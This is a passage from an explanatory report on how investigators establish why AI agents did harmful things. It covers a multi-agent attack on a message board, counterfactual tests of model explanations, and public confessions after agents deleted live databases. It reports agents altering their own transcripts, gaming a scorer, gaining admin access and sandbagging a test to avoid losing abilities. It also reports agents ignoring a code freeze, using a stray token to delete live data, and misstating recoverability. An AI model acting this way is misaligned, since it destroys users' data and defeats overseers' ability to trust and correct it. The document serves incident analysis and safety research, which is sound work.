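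The researchers had both the board's messages and the agents' transcripts, so they could check one against the other, much as crash investigators use two flight recorders. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity because most were missing small parts, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset and erased recent history.

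These gaps are too small to cast doubt on the scale of the attack. They matter more for questions about what one agent did at a given moment, since the missing part might contain the relevant step. The transcripts also had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times of individual actions and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 of them. Their sequence of events is therefore more reliable over hours than over seconds.

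The choice of transcripts an investigator receives can matter as much as gaps within them. OpenAI first provided about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection leaves out agents that saw the board and did nothing wrong, so it can't show how common it was for agents to join the attack. OpenAI later shared 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, including some from the first set, and the investigators significantly expanded and revised their report. They didn't learn until their third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was part of the name of an agent that had been a leading organiser.

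In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, Wijk and colleagues also found clear evidence that the agent had altered the record of some of its own actions. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. Their search missed some cases, so the true share is probably higher, and they can't rule out subtler changes. They considered large-scale tampering unlikely because they would have expected to see some medium-sized attempts as well, and found none.

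At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and those that gave a motive said they wanted to fool the automated scorer of their test rather than people. The agents did not seem interested in altering their chains of thought. An investigator could therefore give the chain of thought more weight than the record of actions in these transcripts, although the record of actions usually deserves more. This wouldn't hold for agents that expected someone to read their reasoning.

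The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to a system that ran the board, and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to change or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they had no transcripts from those last days. An earlier copy would have removed the doubt about whether agents had altered the messages.

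The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent description. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators could not rule out that the model was misleading them deliberately, although they saw no instance of this. They checked what they could by hand, and their safest findings are those with a quoted passage or a count that a person has verified.

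Many of the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had solved the task in the intended way, and they put enormous effort into getting around this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never switched such a check on. The agents' mistake was similar to that of the first officer who tried to relight engines that were still burning. The investigators learned what the agents believed from the transcripts, but they needed information from OpenAI to learn that the belief was false.

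It is harder to establish why the agents behaved this way. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" after the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and the agents' reasoning supports this. Giving the same model solvable and impossible tasks and comparing how often it looks for ways to cheat would test this conclusion, but nobody outside OpenAI could do so. An OpenAI researcher suggested another reason for the cooperation, that training had taught the agents to work with other agents in certain cases. The investigators could not examine that either, because it was outside the agreed questions. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted model and a working copy of the test environment, a later inquiry could still test both explanations.

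## Testing a model's explanation by changing what it cites

An investigator who has the model and a restored session, unlike the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, can check the model's stated reasons with a counterfactual test. The investigator changes one factor that might have influenced the model, reruns it many times, and sees whether its behaviour changes. If the coding agent says it deleted the orders table because of an instruction to keep the database tidy, the investigator removes that instruction and counts how often the agent still deletes the table. The investigator then does the same with factors the agent didn't mention, because one of them may be the real cause.

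### False reasons and omitted causes

A model's explanation can cite a factor that had no effect or omit one that did. A developer who believes a false reason will fix the wrong thing, and one who doesn't know about an omitted factor may leave the real cause in place. Removing only the factors the model cites can show that a cited factor had no effect, but it won't reveal the factors the model omitted.

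*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer "to be helpful". The experimenter then changes the text to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model might switch its answer to "to take credit". A faithful explanation mentions the secrecy if the answer changes and leaves it out if the answer stays the same.

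| | The explanation mentions the factor | The explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the factor changes the behaviour | Faithful | Omitted cause |
| Changing the factor has no effect | False reason | Faithful |

Cheah and colleagues score a model by the correlation, over many questions, between whether the inserted words changed its answer and whether its explanation mentioned them. A score of 1 means the model mentioned exactly the insertions that changed its answer. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, scores 0. A test that penalized only omissions would give a perfect score to a model that cited everything in its prompt.

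### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An investigator restores the coding agent's session to a point before the deletion and reruns it 20 times. In 14 runs, the agent deletes the orders table and cites the instruction to keep the database tidy as its reason. The investigator then runs the session 20 times without that instruction, and another 20 times with the instruction restored but without the line "Do not stop until every test passes", which the agent never cites.

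| Version of the instructions | Runs with a deletion | Rate | Fall in the rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | |
| Without the cited instruction | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | 0.05 ± 0.29 |
| Without the uncited line | 3 of 20 | 0.15 | 0.55 ± 0.25 |

The usual approximate interval for a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, each measured over n runs, is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

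For the uncited line, this gives 0.55 ± 0.25, a fall of 30 to 80 percentage points. The formula is only approximate for samples this small, but the whole interval is also well above zero with more careful methods. So the investigator can report that the line about tests made deletion much more likely, and that the agent's explanation omitted it.

The result for the cited instruction is much less informative. The interval runs from −0.24 to 0.34, so removing the instruction might prevent many deletions, make no difference or cause some. The 20 runs of each version gave no clear sign that the agent's reason was true, but they don't show that it was false. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.10 would take roughly 170 runs of each version. However, the two altered versions differ by 0.50 ± 0.26, so the line about tests mattered more than the tidiness instruction.

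These are rates, but investigators usually want to know about one particular deletion. Without the line about tests, the agent deleted the table in 3 of 20 runs, so at most about 3 of the 14 original deletions would have happened anyway, and at least about 11 depended on the line. If the deletion under investigation was typical of those 14, there is at least about a four in five chance that it depended on the line, before allowing for sampling error.

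An investigator who tries many uncited lines will find some that seem to matter by chance. If 20 lines have no effect, a 95% interval will wrongly exclude zero for about one of them on average. Any line found this way needs a fresh set of runs to confirm its effect.

### The hint experiments

In much of the research on faithful explanation, experimenters choose a possible cause in advance and add it to a question as a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model's answer changes when the hint is present, the hint influenced the answer, and the experimenters check whether the model's explanation cites the hint as an influence.

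In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to models that failed this test. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes those models as interpreting the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed to be settled already. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, applied the test to newer reasoning models and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

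A hint can reveal an omission in a model's explanation only if it changes the model's answer, and many hints don't. Hase and Potts gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. One set of six hints changed its answer 35% of the time on average, and another set of six did so 16% of the time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests become less useful as models improve, because hints seldom change better models' answers. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

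The hint experiments established that a model can use information and conceal this by giving a plausible argument. They don't show how often this happens when nobody has planted a hint, as in most inquiries.

### Whether explanations help to predict the model

Mayne and colleagues start from a different idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer, another AI model in their study, predicts the first model's answer for a second patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it.

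Simulatability gain is the difference that the explanation makes:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Observers who are already right most of the time have little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if observers are right 75% of the time without explanations and 81% with them, the gain is 6 percentage points. The most they could have gained is 25 points, so the normalised gain is 24%. A negative figure means the explanations made the predictions worse.

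Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes.

Despite these averages, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it preferred not to take active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the stated principle.

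Any sensible explanation might also help, whether or not the model had special knowledge of itself. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with models' own explanations. For the GPT-5 models, it was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Other models' explanations therefore provided most of the benefit. This matches the earlier advice to compare an agent's explanation with what a different model infers from the same transcript.

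The study covers yes-or-no decisions about short descriptions, which are much simpler than the choices an agent makes over a long session. A positive gain also describes a model's explanations in general, so it gives an investigator some reason to take them seriously as hypotheses but can't show that a particular explanation is right.

An investigator can also have the model propose the test by asking what change to its instructions would have stopped it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used this approach with ten older open models. Each model classified a text, edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own classification, and then classified the edited version. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often the edit reversed the classification.

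The results also depended on how the researchers asked. Models most often did best when they proposed the edit in the same conversation as the original answer. When Kalyvas and colleagues first had the models identify the key reasons for their answer, the edits were smaller and agreed better with the evidence people had marked as important, but they were less likely to change the model's answer. Asking an agent to list its reasons before proposing a change may therefore make the proposal more convincing but less likely to work.

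### Searching for causes nobody planted

In a real failure, the investigator has to find the factor as well as test it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that does both. It runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigating AI model picks out unexpected behaviour, proposes causes, and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt. A separate judge then assesses whether the results support the explanation.

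In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, which multiplies a random fraction by an input named "max", rounds down, and adds an input named "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs, once describing it as 2 to 9. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, which shows that the cause was what the names suggested and not the particular words "max" and "min".

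Another model invented a file name for a tool call because of a general instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model reported that the file was missing. A developer who saw only the invented name might have tried to make the model more honest, when it was simpler to let it report a problem.

A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave an explanation untested when the behaviour is easy to reproduce. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and rely only on the measured effect of each edit.

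They used these measurements to test three tools that translate a model's activations into descriptions or labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The results were similar when two other models made the predictions, and after many attempts to use the tools more effectively.

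The tools usually identified both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom how the two were related. The causal link was explicit in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. The same tool's output helped in the randomNum case by indicating that Gemma expected a number between "min" and "max". In other cases, the output was irrelevant or misleading.

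Anyone who can run these edits doesn't need a tool to predict their effect. Developers mainly use such tools for questions that are hard to settle by experiment, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The tools may work better on those questions, partly because the behaviour is often more sophisticated than a coding slip. But their failure on simple, checkable cases is a reason to doubt them on harder ones. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as "suggestive evidence". If a developer cites a model's activations as evidence that it broke a rule because it thought the action was legitimate, an investigator should ask what the model did when someone made it clear that the action was forbidden.

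### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Developers can use counterfactual tests to train models to give better explanations. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted word or opinion when it changed their answer and for leaving it out when it didn't. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on questions from datasets the models hadn't seen in training.

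The improvement mostly disappeared when the type of insertion changed. The best such result was a score of 0.178, from a model trained on random words and tested on users' opinions. Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. The models learned to do this, but still did not mention the influence in their explanations. Part of the reported improvement may not be better disclosure, because the researchers judged influence by the models' decisions before training, and those decisions may have changed since.

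Hase and Potts rewarded a model when its chain of thought helped a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. The training improved a monitor's accuracy at detecting the influence of planted hints by 35 percentage points, but improved predictions about ordinary related questions by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints against an answer. Hase and Potts don't try to stop the model from following hints, because a model can defer to an imaginary professor's hint and still give a faithful explanation if it admits doing so.

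Training on more varied cases seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on CHIVE's results to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both also improved on planted hints, which the training had not included, and became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. Training the models to write open-ended explanations, which would be more useful to an investigator, worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers predict the models' behaviour but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific, confident claims that were wrong.

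Researchers disagree about whether this training draws on information that only the model has. Karvonen and colleagues trained a model on data about itself and trained a second model on the same data. The second predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. The researchers gave the open model Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role, trained only to answer questions about the model's behaviour accurately. They tested whether the observer could detect lies, cheating and answers slanted to please the user. They scored it by the chance that it rated a random case with the behaviour above a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

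The observer scored 0.907 on average, compared with 0.776 for asking the model directly and 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data. The observer's lead over the larger models is weaker evidence of inside knowledge than it appears, because an outside model that only read the transcripts scored 0.828 without that training. The larger models may therefore have learned poorly for some reason other than a lack of inside knowledge. The observer's advantage over the outside reader also nearly vanished when both reasoned before answering. The tests mostly measure whether a model misbehaved, so a good observer could show investigators where to look without being able to explain the cause.

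### The model forensics protocol

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model did something worrying, and especially whether it intended harm or was confused. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a two-step protocol in which investigators read the chain of thought to form hypotheses, then change the model's instructions or surroundings to test them. Since nobody knows the true motive, they look for agreement between independent experiments. In a good experiment, the competing hypotheses predict different results.

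Aditya and Gerson applied this approach to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They asked it to improve another company's email seeking money from investors. One of that company's files showed that its main client was using its product to watch and target an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, Kimi disclosed its concerns to the investors in the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the troubling material in the file with something mundane, so the surveillance was clearly relevant to the disclosures.

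The chains of thought suggested several motives, including ethics, the law, and protecting the investors or the company. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single change, reducing disclosure from 65% to 35%. Stating that the investors faced no risk reduced it to 54%, and adding an assessment that the business was lawful reduced it to 56%. Telling Kimi that disclosure would seriously damage the company made almost no difference.

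When Kimi had to justify each change to the email, it cited protecting investors in 100% of the disclosing runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Ranking its reasons by how often it gave them would have put them in the wrong order. But when the researchers asked Kimi to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first, which agrees with the experiments.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the surveillance the same and changed who would receive the email. Kimi disclosed its concerns in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 23% when writing to a regulator and 11% when writing to landlords. A general objection to the surveillance would not produce such large differences. Aditya and Gerson conclude that Kimi was partly trying to protect people who were about to make a financial decision. Removing the ethical content alone would not have revealed this.

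### When causes interact

Changing one factor at a time can miss a real cause. When Aditya and Gerson changed the country of the company seeking money from Myanmar to Sweden, Kimi's disclosure rate fell only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. After they had removed several stronger reasons to disclose, including the ethical and legal ones and the sign that the email was misleading, the same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%. The country mattered only when Kimi had few other reasons to disclose.

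A test that removes only the cited factor can miss its influence when another factor is enough to produce the same action. If either of two instructions would make the coding agent delete a table, removing the one it cited has no effect, and the investigator may wrongly call the agent's reason false. Before doing so, the investigator should also remove the cited instruction from a version that already lacks the other strong influences. Testing every combination soon takes too many runs, since five factors give 32 versions, or 640 runs at 20 runs each. A more practical approach is to remove all the suspected factors first and then put them back one at a time.

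### Edits that don't do what the investigator intended

An edit can leave the model's interpretation of the situation unchanged. Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek's R1 a maths test and a document saying that a score above 50% would lead developers to remove its abilities instead of deploying it. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. Its chain of thought suggested that it was unsure whether the user wanted a low score, so the researchers added a sentence asking for an accurate picture of its maximum ability. R1 still deliberately did badly in 34.9% of runs, so a more worrying motive, such as self-preservation, still seemed possible.

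The chains of thought showed that R1 had often read the new sentence and then reasoned that the document took priority. Together, two more thorough rewrites reduced the rate to 4.2%, so confusion explained nearly all of the behaviour. However, an investigator who keeps rewriting the prompt until the behaviour stops can make a favoured explanation look right. One of the rewrites also removed a sentence about deployment, which could have had its own effect. It helps to write down beforehand what each edit should change in the model's reasoning, and to check for that change as well as for the final behaviour.

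Edits can also introduce a new influence. In another of their experiments, a model had to find a secret number, and it often cheated by searching the computer's files. When the researchers described the task as a casual game instead of a serious test, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The drop may therefore understate how much the serious setting contributed to cheating.

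Even an irrelevant edit can change a model's answer. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose between short profiles, such as those of films, and to state what was missing from one they had rejected. If a model said that the profile didn't mention the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence giving a date and asked again. Other versions added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, or put either sentence in the profile of an option that the model hadn't mentioned.

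In one group of three small models, supplying the missing fact moved choices to the rejected option more than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). This suggests that the stated reason sometimes had a real effect, but a second group of three models showed no significant difference. The strongest result was that the irrelevant sentence moved choices more when Rastogi put it in the rejected profile than in the unmentioned one. An edit close to the text that a model cites can therefore change its behaviour regardless of the edit's content. When testing the coding agent, the investigator should also remove an unimportant line next to the cited instruction and compare the two effects.

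About 32% of the specific complaints in Rastogi's study were that a profile lacked something it contained, which an investigator could discover without rerunning anything. In 17.1% of the responses where Rastogi could check it, the program that recorded the models' choices returned the option the model had just rejected. Left uncorrected, this fault would have produced six significant results instead of four. Someone should therefore read a sample of the reruns to confirm that the program has counted the harmful act correctly.

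Edits can also create situations that would never occur. Mayne and colleagues found that one earlier method of changing a single fact about a cancer patient produced medically inconsistent cases, so they compared pairs of real records instead. Similarly, if the investigator deletes the agent's instruction about tidiness but leaves a later message that refers to it, the agent may react to the inconsistency.

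### Other versions of the model, and people

The result of a counterfactual test applies only to the model tested. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself had apparently admitted to secretly making a test too easy. When a form then asked whether R1 had noticed anything suspicious, it said no in 46.9% of runs. When a whistleblowing employee appeared to have tampered with the test instead, R1 said no in only 7.4% of runs. The same change reduced other models' rates of denial by at most half. An investigator who tested one of those models in place of R1 would have greatly underestimated how much R1's answers depended on who appeared to have tampered with the test.

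The same problem arises when a company updates a model under an unchanged name. A test on the new version may show whether the failure could happen again, but it is weak evidence about why the old version failed. Training a model to explain itself doesn't remove the problem either. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) examined whether a model's explanations still match its behaviour after training changes it. In one experiment with a small model, they did when at least 70% of the explanations used in training matched its current behaviour, but they became unreliable at 60% or less. Developers should therefore retest a model's explanations after any update that substantially changes its behaviour.

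Investigators cannot rerun a human operator's decision in this way. Simulator flights with and without the smell of burning might show whether it affects pilots in general, but not whether it caused the Kegworth commander's mistake.

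## Public explanations by chatbots and agents, compared with later findings

People whose agent has just deleted their data usually ask it why rather than run a counterfactual test. Some post the answer online, and several of these answers made headlines in 2025 and 2026. To judge one, a reader needs to know who asked the question, how they asked it, and what anyone other than the model later established about the answer.

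### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

The company Replit has an AI agent that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with it when the agent deleted his live database. SaaStr, the software business community he founded, says the losses included 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters.

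When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running unauthorised commands and ignoring the freeze, and said it had panicked when database queries came back empty, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that the agent scored its own bad behaviour 95 out of 100 when asked. The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore a database.

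Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. But the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, and Lemkin nearly gave up on his data as a result. He soon wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it was probably guessing.

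The agent also said, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." The project was nine days old, so this was an exaggeration unless the agent was counting earlier work on the data.

Nobody has published evidence that the agent panicked. The remark about empty queries is easier to check, because a log would show what the database returned before the deletion. If the queries did return nothing, the agent may have concluded that there was no data left to lose, which is almost the opposite of panicking. A developer could act on that explanation by making the agent check why a query returned nothing before it deletes anything, but it is much less clear what to change in an agent that "panicked".

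Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack notes, so readers can't tell whether he used the word "panic" first. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* reports that the agent denied the deletion, while Fortune reports that it admitted it. Readers also can't tell which report is right, or whether the agent did both at different times.

Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV. Replit's apps had been using one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. The changes Masad announced did not depend on the agent's motive. Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything.

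### Grok on its suspension and its instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on the social network X. On 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended Grok's account, and users asked it why after it returned. Rizwan (2025) collected the answers in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* Grok called a screenshot of the suspension fake in one reply, but elsewhere it confirmed the suspension and said it was suspended for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Another reply attributed the suspension to answers that people had seen as antisemitic. A reply in French cited Grok's use of American homicide statistics by race, and one in Portuguese suggested bugs or mass reports from users.

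Musk wrote that the suspension "was just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason, according to The Hill. X's press team did not immediately answer The Hill's questions. Gizmodo reports that X had vaguely cited "inappropriate posts". The real cause remains unknown, because Musk didn't say what the error was and had an interest in playing the episode down. He was probably right that Grok didn't know the reason, since X suspended the account and there is no sign that anyone told the chatbot why.

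Grok's suggestion of "bugs" is the closest to Musk's explanation, but Grok made so many guesses that one was likely to be close. The contradictions became visible because many users had asked, in several languages. Someone who saw only the answer about Gaza would have found it persuasive, because it cited the International Court of Justice and human rights groups. Those sources supported Grok's claim about Gaza but were not evidence of why X had suspended the account.

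Three months earlier, Grok had given an explanation that partly held up. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one with a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics. When users asked why, it replied that its "creators at xAI" had told it to address the subject. Two days later, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question. xAI's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

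Grok's statement that it had received an instruction was therefore correct, and the instruction was presumably in its context when it answered. But a model can't determine from the text of an instruction whether the company approved it. Only xAI has said that the change was unauthorised, and the company had an obvious reason to distance itself from the change. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok's prompts later appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Access to the prompts makes later explanations of this kind easier to check.

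It isn't always clear who wrote a chatbot's public statement. In July 2025 Grok's social media account apologised for antisemitic posts and attributed them to an update in code outside the language model. The apology says "we" and mentions a careful investigation, so xAI's staff probably wrote it. It is better treated as the company's finding about its product than as the model's account of itself.

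### The PocketOS confession

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Cursor makes the agent, which was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database. Some reports confused these companies. For example, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic".

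PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It searched for an access token, a kind of digital key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds.

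Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion and published its answer, but not the exact wording of his question or the agent's earlier reasoning. The agent quoted a rule against guessing and admitted, "that's exactly what I did". It said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked this or read Railway's documentation. It also said it had acted on its own initiative to fix the credentials, and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given".

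Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the company's servers received a valid deletion command, sent with a token that gave access to the customer's entire account. Railway would have its own records of the command and the token's access, but it would be less able to confirm what the agent was trying to do or where it found the token. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be wary of the details because some came from the chatbot. Crane doesn't say which parts of his timeline come from logs, so his account and the agent's may not be independent.

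The agent's stated reason fits the order of events, and its assumption about staging would explain why it ran the dangerous command. But anyone told that an agent had wiped live data while working on a test system would probably guess the same explanation. The log could at least show whether the agent had looked up the volume or opened the documentation.

The confession also overstates the agent's guilt. Apart from the remark about guessing, the only rule it quotes forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. The agent deleted the volume through Railway, not through Git, which is software that tracks changes to code. A sensible reader would still take the rule as a warning against such deletions, but ignoring that warning is different from violating every rule the agent had. The agent also called deleting a volume "irreversible", but Railway later recovered the data.

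Crane, not the agent, made the most important false claim about the incident. He wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume and that his newest usable copy was three months old. This was a reasonable conclusion at the time, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and thirty hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. Crane later confirmed that he had his data back (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident summary labelled as AI-generated, still states that the agent deleted all the backups.

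Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's design made it easy to create one with too much access. Both sides have something at stake, since Crane had contacted a lawyer and Railway had customers to reassure. An outside investigator could settle much of this by looking at the token page as it was in April.

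### An agent that reported its own accident

In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own. Alexander Antipov (2026) describes what followed in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), based on the developer's Reddit post. The agent's routine progress reports stopped. Without being asked or accused of anything, it wrote that it had to pause and check for possible damage, and then told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

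The agent was right about what had happened. It had run a command in Prisma, a tool for managing databases, that needs a "shadow" database. Prisma empties this database before using it, and the agent had given it the address of the live one. The reset affected all 22 tables. Two disappeared because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated files that didn't include them, and the other 20 were left empty. This supports the agent's explanation, since an ordinary deletion would not have left empty tables behind.

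Because the agent reported its mistake promptly, the developer could start repairs at once, with backups that covered part of the data. But the report doesn't establish why the agent made the mistake. According to Antipov's headline, the agent confused the live database with a test one. It might instead have known that the database was live but not that Prisma would empty it. A warning label on the live database could prevent the first mistake but might not prevent the second. The agent's chain of thought from just before the command might show which mistake it made.

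Evidence that the deletion happened doesn't show that the agent was right to say "I am to blame", which is a judgement about responsibility. The developer had chosen to let it run commands on a live database without approval. The case also relies on the developer's word, because no outsider appears to have examined the logs.

### Carelessness and a deleted Reddit post

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. It deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, Claude told him, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Baude recovered the files from Dropbox. Riley Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, writes that recovery was possible only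 because Dropbox kept old versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

The deletion is not in doubt, but "carelessness" explains very little about why it happened. Claude might have written a faulty renaming command, mistaken the originals for temporary copies, or deleted the old versions before saving the new ones. People could call any of these careless, but each would need a different fix. The opening words also suggest that Baude had already complained, and models readily name a fault when accused of one.

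A case from September 2026 is even harder to assess. A developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Cross says that the developer had told Claude Code to change only a test copy, and blames a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder's contents appear inside another. If the test copy contained such a link, a command to empty the copy could have reached the real files. This explanation is plausible, and someone could test it by building the same folders. But TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has deleted the Reddit post in which the story appeared, so the public can no longer examine the original report, although its exact figures make it sound well documented.

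### What a quoted confession leaves out

Headlines about these incidents often quote or summarise the agent's admission. SFist's (2025) headline on the Replit case presented the agent's panic as fact. Gizmodo's headline, *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*, drew attention to the PocketOS agent's tone. According to Mallett's headline, the same agent "then apologized", but the answer Crane published contains admissions and no apology.

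A confession makes a good headline because it has a culprit and a motive, but it is more useful for other customers to know that the hosting company's tokens allow too much access. Crane put the confession in his title but spent most of his post on tokens, confirmation steps and backups. He wrote that it wasn't "a story about one bad agent or one bad API". Leib reports that the post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, and many people who repeated the story probably remembered the confession better than the problem with the tokens.

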